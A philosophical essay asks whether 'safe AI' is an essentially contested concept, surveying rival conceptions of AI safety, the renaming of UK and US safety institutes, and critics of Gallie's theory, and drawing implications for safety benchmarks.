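# Is AI safety an essentially contested concept, and what follows for benchmarks

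## What people mean by "safe AI"

"Safe AI" is a label that companies, governments and researchers give to artificial intelligence systems whose risks they consider under control. They do not agree on which risks those are. Some mean the risk that a very capable system might cause a catastrophe. Others mean the risk of any harm, including a biased loan decision or a chatbot that makes a lonely user lonelier. The disagreement may be a confusion that a careful definition would end, or safe AI may be what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use inevitably involves endless, reasonable disputes about what its proper use is. In that case, no definition will end the argument, and anyone who wants to measure safety will have to do so while people still disagree about what it means.

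A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring a model's responses. Evaluators can give the same set to any model, so they use the scores to compare models. Developers cite safety scores when they decide to release a model, auditors cite them as evidence, and legislators have begun to write safety testing into law. But someone has to choose what goes into the set. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives two examples of what an evaluator might test: whether a language model will produce hate speech, and whether it will explain how to synthesise dangerous chemicals. If one model does worse on hate speech and another does worse on chemistry, nobody can say which is safer, or combine the two results into one score, without taking a side on what safety is.

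Governments have been wary of the word "safe". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new institute would test advanced models but would not aim to designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Ministers expected its results to inform the decisions of governments and companies. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described as a test of hacking capabilities. Officials had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what the testers would count as a danger.

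Fearnley and Habli (2025) point out in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that in older industries, compliance with engineering standards often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. If the same happens with AI, the people who write the tests will decide what counts as "safe" for legal purposes, even if philosophers never agree on what the word means.

### Concept and conception

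"AI safety" usually names a research field, and "safe AI" a property that someone claims for a system, but the two are easy to confuse. For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a project belongs to the field of AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would help a funder sort grant applications, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether a diagnostic tool is safe, because it sets no level of harm at which a system stops being safe. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "AI safety" for the property, which a system has if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use.

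AI safety as a field is still connected to safety as a property of systems. A researcher who thinks work on bias belongs in the field will normally think a biased system is less safe because of its bias. Disputes about what belongs in the field are therefore indirect evidence about the property.

A further distinction, between a concept and a conception, explains how people can disagree about safe AI without talking past each other. Three flatmates agree to split the rent fairly. One thinks fairness means equal shares, another thinks whoever has the big bedroom should pay more, and the third, who earns the least, thinks income should count. They can disagree because they share a concept, the fair split, but each has a different conception of it, a worked-out view of what it requires. For AI, the shared concept is roughly that a safe system does not expose people to harm it should not expose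 them to. Almost everyone would accept this, but it leaves open almost every question about what safety requires.

### Four conceptions of safe AI

Many people associate "AI safety" with preventing a catastrophe from advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Catastrophic Conception and consider it as old as the phrase. They find it in the self-description of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that helped to found the field, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where its researchers exchange work. They also find it in a 2021 research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI researchers, which emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". The reasoning is roughly that as systems get better at pursuing distant goals without supervision, those goals may conflict with human ones. Since resources are useful for nearly any goal, such systems would tend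 to accumulate them, and people could lose control. A chatbot might be safe in this sense even if it is rude, prejudiced and wrong about medicine.

Some people count every kind of harm when they judge whether an AI system is safe. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), written to advise the White House, said that "AI safety is expansive" and included harms ranging from discrimination to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that Fearnley and Habli quote, had asked for an equally broad definition in 2023. Its list covered accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and "upstream" harms such as poor labour practices during a system's development. Upstream harms are a problem for benchmark builders because they can't find out how a company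 treated the workers who labelled its data by prompting its system.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this wide conception is the best one for the field, but they do not think it covers everything. In their view, questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or about justice for people whom a system has already harmed, are mostly not about reducing harm. They also observe that many researchers would endorse the wide conception if asked, but work as if they held a narrower one.

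Safety engineers define safety in terms of risk. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely reduce it to zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and the answer depends on who is judging and what else is at stake. Habli treats this as a social judgement, which the people exposed to the risk, or representatives they trust, should help to make. The word "use" matters as much, because risk depends on what a system is for and where it operates. An engineer can ask how likely a driverless car is to misread a "slow down" sign in fog, and what would follow. This is much harder to do for a general-purpose model, because its developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose or a setting. The advisory committee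 similarly concluded that a model that writes a convincing phishing email has made no technical error, so examining the model alone will not settle whether its use is safe.

The phishing email also belongs to a conception centred on attack and misuse. Lin and colleagues would rather call this security, and they use a textbook case to explain why. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob uses to detect accidental corruption. Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can compute a new checksum, so Alice needs cryptography to protect against her. Because accidents and adversaries require different tools, Lin and colleagues conclude that they should have different names. General usage has not followed this distinction. As they note, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts the prevention of malicious use as part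 of safety.

"Security" is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues define it as a system's resilience against attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Officials who speak of AI and national security tend to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI, which a criminal can do through a paid subscription without attacking the system.

A bank's model might reject creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from others. If all harms count, the model is unsafe. Someone concerned with catastrophe will call it unjust but not a safety problem, and someone concerned with attackers will find no attacker. The engineer's answer depends on which harms are counted. Safety engineers have traditionally counted damage to health, property and the environment, which would exclude discrimination, but Habli would include it. The four conceptions differ over which harms count,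 how much risk is too much, and whether it matters that somebody meant the harm. Because they address different questions, one document can combine several of them, as the British institute's founding paper did by listing misuse, societal harms, weak safeguards and loss of control.

### How the meaning widened

Fearnley and Habli think this spread has a history. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual expansion of harm-related concepts. For example, "bullying" in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. The concept crept horizontally, to new kinds of thing, when people applied it to adults at work and to messages online, and vertically, to milder things, when they applied it to acts that nobody intended or repeated.

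Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' conception of safety, with its traditional list of harms. They argue that safety in AI has since crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democratic processes, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. It has also crept vertically within the category of health. Engineers used to count death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Researchers now also discuss anxiety, emotional dependence on chatbots and low mood as safety issues, and some have proposed benchmarks for offensive language or for effects on mental health. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. A chatbot talks to millions of people about anything, so it can do them kinds of harm that a nuclear plant's control system, which did a few well-understood things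 inside a closed boundary, could not.

They avoid calling the expansion progress or decline, but they list its benefits and drawbacks. A wider concept pushes people who manage risk to look at how harms interact over a system's whole life. It also improves safety cases, the structured arguments developers make to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, because developers can no longer assume that everyone means physical injury and have to spell out which harms the argument covers. The drawbacks they list are that the field has split into factions, the discipline has more to do than it can manage, and the word "safety" is in danger of meaning nothing in particular. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Blurred boundaries also make it easier for a company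 to pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

The mapping is useful, but how much of the change counts as creep depends on where one starts. Existential risk is a late addition only if the history begins with engineering. Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the preceding decade, the people who used the phrase were a small group worried about catastrophe. For them, existential risk was the original meaning and bias was added later. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, where they explain that they are tracking a shift from safety in general to AI safety as well as a change over time. They also rely on well-chosen quotations and do not count how often people used the word in each sense in different years, so their evidence is stronger on whether the wide uses exist than on when those uses became dominant.

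Albergotti, a technology journalist, was reporting a complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for longer than almost anyone. Yudkowsky wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI gives fair loans, arguing that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, advised people to say "deepfakes" when that is what they mean. Albergotti agreed, and asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also taking on discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

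This is a persuasive argument about agencies but a weaker one about meaning, because one body can inspect brakes and another can prosecute drunk drivers while both work on road safety. The political worry in the same article is harder to dismiss. Someone who had attended a panel of the advisory committee that week feared that, if bioweapons and content moderation shared a label, conservatives would come to see all of it as "woke AI". Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, rejected the premise, saying that the foundational work had always used a broad definition and that the British government had tried to narrow it. The committee sided with the broad definition in the findings it published two months later.

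### The institutes change their names

Governments then moved the other way. In November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The dangers named there were weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. The document did not mention loss of control, one of the four priorities of 2023.

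Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a founding paper that had promised evaluations of biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The two are consistent only if the institute had never given those evaluations much weight, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, did say that the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle (2025) also wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better described the existing focus. Critics thought more than the name was changing. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation as a turn towards military and national security uses.

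The American institute began similarly. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) reported that its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) connected with planned dismissals at the institute. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed its evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the description no longer included individual rights. By October 2026 Reuters'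 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) referred to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the same body under a third name.

These statements are good evidence of what ministers wanted to emphasise, but weaker evidence of what the staff test. In May 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium and announced a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of the renamed consortium's six task groups is to work on chemical and biological security, and another has "Bias Effects" in its title.

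## Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, introduced a group of concepts that includes art, democracy, social justice and Christianity by contrasting two disagreements about a picture. People who disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera normally mean the same thing by "oils", but people who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may have different ideas of what a work of art is. "Safe AI" belongs in Gallie's group only if it has the features that he thought its members share.

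Gallie noticed that people keep arguing over such concepts even after they realise that they are using a word for different purposes. Each side maintains that its own use is the proper one and gives reasons. In practical life, people usually attribute this to a clash of interests or tastes and treat the reasons as rationalisations. Gallie accepted that this is often right, but he claimed that some of these disputes are "perfectly genuine": no argument will resolve them, yet both sides have respectable arguments and evidence. He used an invented sport to explain how this could be possible.

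### A championship without points

Gallie's sport is something like skittles, in which players bowl at a set of objects. Each team has its own style. One relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. There are no official judges or points system. Play never stops, so no team holds the title for a fixed season. The champions are whichever team the spectators think plays best. Each team has a core of loyal supporters and attracts floating supporters through the quality of its bowling, the loudness of its loyal supporters' applause and the persuasiveness of their comments.

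At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Everyone may agree that this team is the "effective" champion, but followers of other teams do not conclude that it bowls best. They call their own team "the true champions" or "morally the champions" and keep trying to convert everyone else. Gallie insists that they do this because they believe their team plays the game best and want others to accept the standard by which they judge it, not just because they want to be in the majority.

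The styles overlap. The team whose fans boast of its "sheer-speed attack" still has to aim, because a fast ball in the wrong direction hits nothing, and the accurate team has to bowl hard enough to knock something over. The supporters therefore agree on the ingredients of good bowling but disagree about how much each one matters.

### The five defining conditions

Gallie used the example to illustrate five conditions that together define an essentially contested concept.

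1. The concept is appraisive. To apply it is to credit someone or something with an achievement that people value, as fans do when they call a team "the champions".
2. The achievement is internally complex. It has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe the achievement in various ways, because they can rank its parts in different orders without contradicting themselves. One fan puts speed first and another puts direction first.
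4. The achievement is open, which means that it can change considerably with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict or prescribe. On an alley that suits fast bowling, the fast team's fans will admire its sheer pace. On one that doesn't, they may admire what speed can do "when everything seems against it".
5. The people who use the concept know that others contest their use of it, and they have at least some appreciation of the others' criteria. In Gallie's phrase, they use it "both aggressively and defensively".

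The first four conditions describe an achievement that people could disagree about, but they are not enough to define a contested concept, because everyone might happen to rank the parts in the same order. The fifth condition requires people to use the concept knowing that others dispute their use, and roughly why. A supporter who calls the fast-bowling team "the champions" meets this condition if they know that others call the accurate team the champions and roughly understand their reasons. Simply liking fast bowling is a preference and doesn't meet it.

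In a footnote, Gallie sketches why the first four conditions are all necessary. Facts that vary along several dimensions can be sorted in more than one way. A librarian can arrange books by subject or by date, and without some special purpose it would be silly to insist that one arrangement is correct. When people describe achievements, however, they want to persuade each other about what to admire, and one description may serve that purpose better than another, so the concept has to be appraisive. It also has to be open, because otherwise experience might eventually show that one ranking is more acceptable to everybody. In the invented sport this can't happen, since tomorrow's conditions may bring out a virtue in some team's bowling that nobody had noticed. Gallie also suspected that no purely descriptive concept would be complex, variously describable and open all at once.

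### Contested or only confused

Gallie then raised the objection that the teams may not be playing the same game. One may be trying to put on a first-class display of fast bowling and another of straight bowling. Both aims are proper, and they conflict only because the fans use "champions" for two different things. People sometimes spend years arguing over a word that turns out to cover two concepts. The fans may believe they are all watching the same game, but that belief may be mistaken. The five defining conditions do not rule out the possibility that the fans are using one word for two concepts.

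So Gallie added two further conditions, which are meant to justify continued use of the concept by showing that its users are not merely confused.

One condition is that everybody's use of the concept descends from an exemplar, an original case or tradition whose authority they all accept. Suppose there was once a great team, or a line of great teams, that bowled fast, straight and with a lot of spin. Everyone in the league agrees that this is how to play. Each modern team developed its style by imitating and adapting the old one, but each took a different feature to be central. The fast team and the accurate team therefore share a dispute over which of them is carrying on that way of playing. They can't settle it by copying the old team exactly, because following an exemplar means reviving its way of doing things in new circumstances.

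The other condition is that it must be plausible that continuous rivalry between the concept's users allows them to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement "in optimum fashion". The fast team would hardly have become so fast if it had not been trying to win supporters from the accurate team, and vice versa. This benefit gives all the teams a reason to keep competing for the same title, but it doesn't settle which team is best.

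Gallie called this defence "conditional in the extreme". Rivalry might ruin the activity people are competing over. It might also do too much harm in other ways, for example if the players and fans neglected their work and became poor, or if the league split into savage political camps.

Gallie compared the contest between rival uses of a concept with competition between scientific hypotheses, which also improves the rivals. But scientists have generally accepted methods for choosing between hypotheses, and most theories eventually lose. A contested use of a concept never suffers this kind of "knock-out", which raises the question of how changing sides could ever be rational.

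Gallie answered with the example of a wavering fan who only slightly prefers the accurate team. One day the fast team bowls so well that she sees more clearly what she had admired in the old exemplar, and she changes sides. The performance doesn't convert more committed supporters of the accurate team, but it shakes them, and they recognise that their team will have to respond. Gallie argued that the fan's change of mind is justified, given what she knew and why she had supported the accurate team, even though the same performance doesn't oblige everyone else to follow her. He conceded that psychology or personal history may explain why one style originally appealed to her. This gives reason a modest role, but if evidence never changed anyone's mind, it would be hard to tell a contested concept from a clash of tastes.

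### Democracy as a test case

Gallie worked through democracy more fully than his other real examples. He focused on the aspiration to greater equality that people have expressed, in revolts, constitutions and party programmes, against governments that prolong gross inequality. He considered this more basic than whether a particular country lives up to its democratic claims or which institutions produce democratic results, and he set those questions aside.

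Democracy in this sense is appraisive. Gallie thought that it had become the leading term of political approval over the previous 150 years, and that the main question about any major policy, apart from efficiency and security, was now whether it was democratic.

It is also complex, and people describe it in different ways. Gallie listed three views of what it primarily means:

- most citizens can choose their government and remove it;
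- all citizens can attain political office, whatever their race, creed or sex;
- citizens take an active and continuous part in political life at every level.

Equal access to office and active participation come in degrees, so people can easily disagree about how much each matters, and political scientists who measure democracy have to choose how to weigh them. The power to remove a government is harder for Gallie's theory to accommodate, because many people in the West regard it as an absolute requirement, which leaves less room for rival rankings. Gallie replied that this view is confused. He argued that a government might well respond to public opinion without competitive elections if society had equal access to office and wide participation, and that people who insist on elections mistake the way democracy developed in the West for a universal rule. Many readers will find this the weakest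 step in his case, since citizens without elections have no assured way to remove a government that stops responding to them.

Democracy meets the remaining defining conditions more easily. It is open because people raise or lower their democratic targets as circumstances change. People also plainly use the word against rival uses. Some critics would say that "democracy" has no single general use to contest, but Gallie replied that a single general use can consist of several competing uses. The exemplar is a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality. Gallie thought that this tradition, though vague, still has influence, and pointed to the many and varied movements that claim inspiration from the French Revolution.

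Gallie declined to predict whether democracy would meet the last condition, that competition over the word is likely to improve the democratic tradition. In 1956 governments on both sides of the Cold War called themselves democratic, and he asked whether the competition might instead "help fan the flames of conflict" between groups and nations that already had other reasons to fight. By his account, democracy does meet the five conditions that define a contested concept and has an exemplar.

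Gallie did not think this disqualified the example. None of his real cases fits all seven conditions precisely, and he asked only that they fit well enough to explain how people argue. He also wondered what would happen if everyone accepted that democracy is essentially contested. People might value their opponents as a permanent source of criticism and argue better as a result, or they might give up hope of converting their opponents and decide to get rid of them. He thought the second possibility gave too much credit to people who will reason only as long as they expect to win.

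### Painful days

Gallie was probably wrong to suspect that no purely descriptive concept could be complex, variously describable and open. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, argues that these three features appear wherever whether a word applies depends on several dimensions and nothing fixes how much each one counts. His main example is "painful".

How painful something is depends at least on how intense the pain is and how long it lasts. If one day has long, mild pain and another has short bursts of severe pain, someone who gives more weight to intensity will call the second day more painful, and someone who gives more weight to duration may choose the first. Both understand the word, and both may have all the facts about the two days. New circumstances can also give people new reasons to weight one dimension more heavily, and nobody can list those reasons in advance.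 So "painful" is complex, variously describable and open.

The example works only if "painful" is not a value term. Pain is usually bad, and some philosophers hold that to feel pain is partly to evaluate something. Väyrynen replies that these are theories about pain, not about the meaning of the word. Someone who denies that being painful makes an experience bad may well be wrong, but they have not misunderstood the word. Other examples are further from human feeling. Biologists use several criteria to decide what counts as a species. They count coyotes and wolves as separate species although the two can interbreed, and they assign many organisms that reproduce asexually to a single species. Economists define money by three functions: it is a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value. These functions can conflict, and people arguing about whether something is money can weight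 them differently.

This is a strong argument against using contestability to separate value terms from descriptive ones. It does less damage to Gallie's full theory, because Väyrynen gives little role to the exemplar or to the mutual recognition of rival uses, and does not discuss whether competition improves anything. But it does weaken some evidence, because showing that a concept has many parts, and that people weight them differently, shows only that the concept resembles "painful".

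Disputes about descriptive words can still matter a lot. A hospital that is short of pain relief may have to decide whom to treat first: a patient with short peaks of intense pain, or one with slightly less intense but chronic pain. A doctor might count the chronic condition as more painful because it is more disabling. Her values affect how she applies the word "painful", although the word itself does not express a value.

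Väyrynen also points out that people sometimes settle such disputes by negotiation. Two cooks who disagree about whether a curry is spicy may be deciding how hot to make it. People who disagree about distributive justice can agree, for a particular policy, to put equality of opportunity ahead of equality of income. Sometimes they don't need to agree, because the policy options rank the same on either view. A negotiated standard can still be a bad one. If two people agree that anybody with a thousand dollars to spend is rich, outsiders could reasonably object. Where negotiation works, the dispute is endless only in the sense that somebody can always reopen it.

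Gallie's label may also cover several kinds of disagreement. When people argue about what is just, they may be arguing about how to apply the word on a given occasion, what the word should mean in general, what justice is, or which features make an arrangement just. Väyrynen thinks complexity and openness can appear in each kind of disagreement. He therefore doubts that "essentially contested" picks out a single phenomenon or does much to explain a disagreement.

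### Who inherits the tradition

If complexity and openness are so common, a defender of Gallie needs something else to distinguish essentially contested concepts. For Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, that feature is the exemplar, which he says most of Gallie's readers have played down, rejected or ignored.

Evnine's main example is Christianity in the United States, which he admits to simplifying. Some Christians see its essence in self-reliance, personal responsibility and punishment, and others see it in charity, forgiveness and peace activism. The two outlooks could easily be given different names, but neither side would accept that, because each claims to be the true heir of the same tradition, which includes the Bible, the life of Jesus and the early church. Evnine describes them as fighting over "who gets to keep the family silver". On this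 reading, their argument only appears to be about a definition. Each side is tempted to define Christianity by the features it has inherited, since that definition would settle the dispute in its favor.

This also explains why argument can't settle the matter. Evnine imagines two children who both claim their parents' cow. The younger says the parents loved her more, and the elder says that among their neighbours the firstborn inherits. A court could decide between them. Religious and political traditions have no such court, so Evnine concludes that there is no determinate answer to which side is the rightful heir. Evidence is still relevant, since a historian might show that people at the time thought a supposedly central feature was a minor one.

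The philosopher Ernest Gellner objected that the way a concept works now does not depend on its history. He asked whether churches and sects would treat each other any differently if historians proved that Jesus never existed. Evnine replies that the exemplar is an early stage of a tradition, with its texts, institutions, practices and stories, rather than a single person. Stories about Jesus could play the same part in the contest whether or not they are true.

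Evnine's defence excludes freedom, power and social justice, although they are among the examples that writers cite most often. Democracy qualifies only as the name of a historical movement, like liberalism, and not as a political idea. Christianity qualifies but religion in general does not, because people can settle by stipulation whether Marxism counts as a religion. Evnine also gives up part of Gallie's theory. He thinks contests are endemic to traditions but not strictly essential to them, since a tradition could in principle have only one claimant. He also doubts that rivalry does much good outside a few playful cases such as sport and art. Christians have burnt and tortured each other over their inheritance, and people who believed they needed their opponents would to some extent be pretending to fight them.

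A narrow theory may still be better than one that covers every argument about an important word. A theory without the exemplar needs another object common to both sides. Otherwise, there is no reply to the critic who thinks the two sides are talking about different things.

### Whether one side can be right

Evnine holds that no side in such a contest is objectively right. Mason (1993), in *The notion of an essentially contested concept*, denies that this follows from the notion itself. He argues that reasonable people may disagree about how to interpret a political concept even though one interpretation is correct and the others are mistaken. A later chapter of the same book, *Integrating rational and non-rational explanations*, adds that someone may know that a belief is wrong without having an argument that must satisfy every reasonable person. An endless dispute between reasonable people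 therefore requires only that nobody can prove the answer to everyone, not that the question has no right answer. So a person can call justice essentially contested and still think that some views of justice are false.

But if there may be a right answer, it is less clear why people fail to agree on it. In *Differences in values*, Mason examines one of the most common explanations, that political disputes come down to values and that argument can't resolve these the way it can resolve disputes over facts. His own explanation relies more on how people argue. In morals and politics, few authorities are respected by all sides, and consensus is not a main aim of discussion. He also points to the reasons people have for their beliefs and to psychological and social influences on them. The nature of the concept shows that reasonable disagreement is possible, but in his view it does not explain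 why the disagreement is so hard to end.

Väyrynen's examples give this some support. The criteria for a species are complex and open, but Väyrynen notes that people rarely contest them in practice. If a concept's structure were enough to produce endless argument, biologists should argue about species much as voters argue about justice. They don't, which suggests that factors outside the concept make a large difference, such as whether people accept the same experts and how badly they need to agree.

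### The missing proof

Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie and his critics, finds that attempts to make a firm case that such concepts exist "have arguably failed". No condition on Gallie's list, and no clear combination of them, guarantees an endless dispute. Pennanen thinks the list mixes conditions about what a word means (appraisal, complexity, various descriptions and openness) with conditions about how people use it in an argument (the recognition of rivals, the exemplar and useful competition). The legal theorist Pritam Baruah objected that the conditions describe what is true when people disagree but do not explain why they disagree, a criticism Pennanen considers generally fair. People might share an appraisive and complex concept and still appraise everything in the same way.

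Even the bowling example has a flaw. Everyone in the league already agrees that the champion is the team that plays the game best. As Pennanen points out, they disagree about what it is to play well. The contested concept would then be good bowling rather than "the champions", the concept Gallie named.

The political theorist Terence Ball criticized the word "essentially", arguing that a list of past disagreements, however long, can't prove that people must always disagree. Mason suggested, and Ball later accepted, that political concepts are always contestable, but that whether anyone is contesting them at a given time depends on circumstances. Gallie's revised version of 1964, which Pennanen quotes, leaves room for this by allowing that the parties might agree to a "moratorium" on their competition, for moral unity or other reasons.

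The most serious difficulty, which Gallie had tried to solve with the exemplar, is explaining how conflicting uses can be uses of a single concept. Pennanen raises this problem in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*. Differences large enough to cause a dispute also seem large enough to mean that the uses involve different concepts. Newey (2001) goes further in *Philosophy, politics and contestability* and argues that the general thesis violates plausible limits on what it takes to possess a concept.

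Pennanen himself thinks that a concept becomes contested when people use it to propose solutions to an important human problem they share, and try to persuade each other. He therefore stops looking for a special kind of concept. In Finland, for example, campaigners wanted the law to open marriage to same-sex couples, which it did from 1 March 2017. Some opponents replied that marriage is by definition a union between a man and a woman, because it is a Christian concept. Pennanen doubts that a definition could have settled the argument, because each side would have rejected the other's. Yet both sides were trying to say how society should order a union between partners, so they had a common subject even if their concepts of marriage were not exactly the same.

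This leaves open whether there are essentially contested concepts in Gallie's sense, but it means that nobody can establish that a concept is one just by analysing the word. They also have to look at how people argue about the concept and consider whether something simpler would explain the argument.

### Simpler explanations

Ambiguity is the easiest to check. If one person says that cats make good pets, and another disagrees because they count tigers as cats, the argument ends once each learns what the other meant. In a harder case, one can give each meaning its own name, as Evnine considers doing with two senses of "conservatism", and see whether the argument continues. It may continue because both sides want the old word for the prestige or money it brings, which would be a conflict of interest and not a contested concept.

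Vagueness causes disputes about borderline cases. People may disagree about whether a man of average height is tall, but they agree that "tall" is about height and that giants are tall. With a contested concept, they may disagree about central cases or about which features matter. This difference doesn't fully separate the two kinds of concept, because Gallie's concepts are also vague in a way. One proper use of "democratic" doesn't reliably show what the same speaker will call democratic next. So a vague concept may also be contested, but its vagueness isn't enough to show that it is.

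Factual disagreement can look like disagreement about a concept when the facts are hard to establish. People who argue about the justice of the death penalty often also disagree about whether it deters violent crime, and the evidence on deterrence is mixed. To test whether their disagreement is only factual, one can ask whether it would continue if they accepted the same facts. Some of them would probably change their minds about the penalty. Others would still disagree, just as two people can know exactly how long and how intense each pain was on two different days and still disagree about which day was more painful.

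Conflict of interest is the hardest to exclude, because people with something to gain also give reasons. Väyrynen describes two colleagues who disagree about whether their shared office is cold. One is afraid of falling ill at the busiest time of the year, and the other has a date that evening and doesn't want to sweat. They are arguing about the word "cold", but each wants control of the heating. If they swapped circumstances, they would probably swap opinions too. Gallie's wavering fan suggests another test, whether good arguments ever persuade people to adopt a view that does nothing for their interests. Most real disputes will have a mixed result, since the same person can have a stake in the outcome, be wrong about some of the facts and still have a defensible view of what the concept requires.

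## Whether "safe AI" meets the conditions

A chatbot might refuse every request for help with weapons, however it is worded, but give poor advice to people in distress, such as recommending a productivity app to someone who has stopped eating and can't face their family. People with different conceptions of safe AI will disagree about whether this chatbot is safe, so it is a useful case for applying Gallie's seven conditions.

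### An achievement or an absence

Gallie held that an essentially contested concept must credit someone or something with an achievement. Safety seems to fit this condition poorly, because it consists of harms not happening. A pocket calculator, for example, will never help anyone make a nerve agent, but people don't regard that as an achievement.

Habli acknowledges that his definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", describes an absence, but he pairs it with a version that begins "protection from". Protection is something people do, by adjusting technology and working practices as conditions change, and freedom from risk is the result. When people call a capable system safe, they normally credit this work. The chatbot may well have learned enough chemistry to answer the question about nerve agents, but it refuses because its developers trained it to. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and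 Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, take a similar view from systems engineering. Safety emerges from how the parts of a system, including the people who run it, interact, and somebody has to maintain it by enforcing constraints. If they are right, a system may have avoided accidents only by luck.

In *The concept of security*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1997) raised a harder objection about a neighbouring term. He doubted some scholars' claim that national security is essentially contested, though he left the question open. Neorealists, who think security is a state's most important goal, will regard a more secure state as a more successful one. But the earlier theorist Arnold Wolfers thought that some states care more about gaining new things than about keeping what they have. For Wolfers, saying that one state has more security than another is no more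 a compliment than saying that it has more land.

The objection has less force against "safe AI". A developer may release a less safe model because it is more useful, but will normally see the lost safety as a drawback. "Unsafe" is a criticism whoever uses it. So the concept is appraisive when people apply it to capable systems, even if calling a calculator "safe" only describes it.

### Parts and how people rank them

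Safe AI easily meets the condition of complexity. In Habli's account, a judgement of safety depends on the kind of harm, its likelihood and severity, who bears the risk, and whether anyone intended the harm. Intent alone doesn't settle the judgement, because a surgeon intends to cut a patient and the expected benefit justifies it. The chatbot's actual weakness, poor advice, differs in almost all these respects from the one its developers prevented, help with a weapon. Poor advice is probably common, usually does little damage but occasionally a great deal, and harms the people who use the product. Help with a weapon would rarely lead to an attack, but it could kill thousands of people who had never used the chatbot, and it would involve a crime.

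People also rank these parts differently. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats safety as keeping risks, including discrimination, within acceptable limits in normal use. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, mainly covered models that might cause mass casualties or huge financial damage. Wang concludes that a model could be safe by the bill's standard and fail the Blueprint's, or follow the Blueprint and still cause critical harm. The chatbot might well meet the bill's standard but not the Blueprint's.

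Philosophers have long defended the moral outlooks behind both rankings, and neither is unreasonable. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe two camps, Alignment and Ethics, while warning that both are stereotypes. The Alignment camp worries about uncontrollable AI, and its research mainly expresses the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations. The Ethics camp worries about social harms that AI already causes, and gives more weight to equality or to the people who carry the heaviest burdens.

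Some rankings are unreasonable, though. An evaluator who counted a rude reply as heavily as a death would have a poor grasp of safety rather than an unusual conception of it. A system that will probably kill everyone is unsafe on any ranking, even if it treats people fairly. Avoiding that outcome is a requirement of safety rather than one ingredient among several, much as many people regard the power to remove a government as a requirement of democracy.

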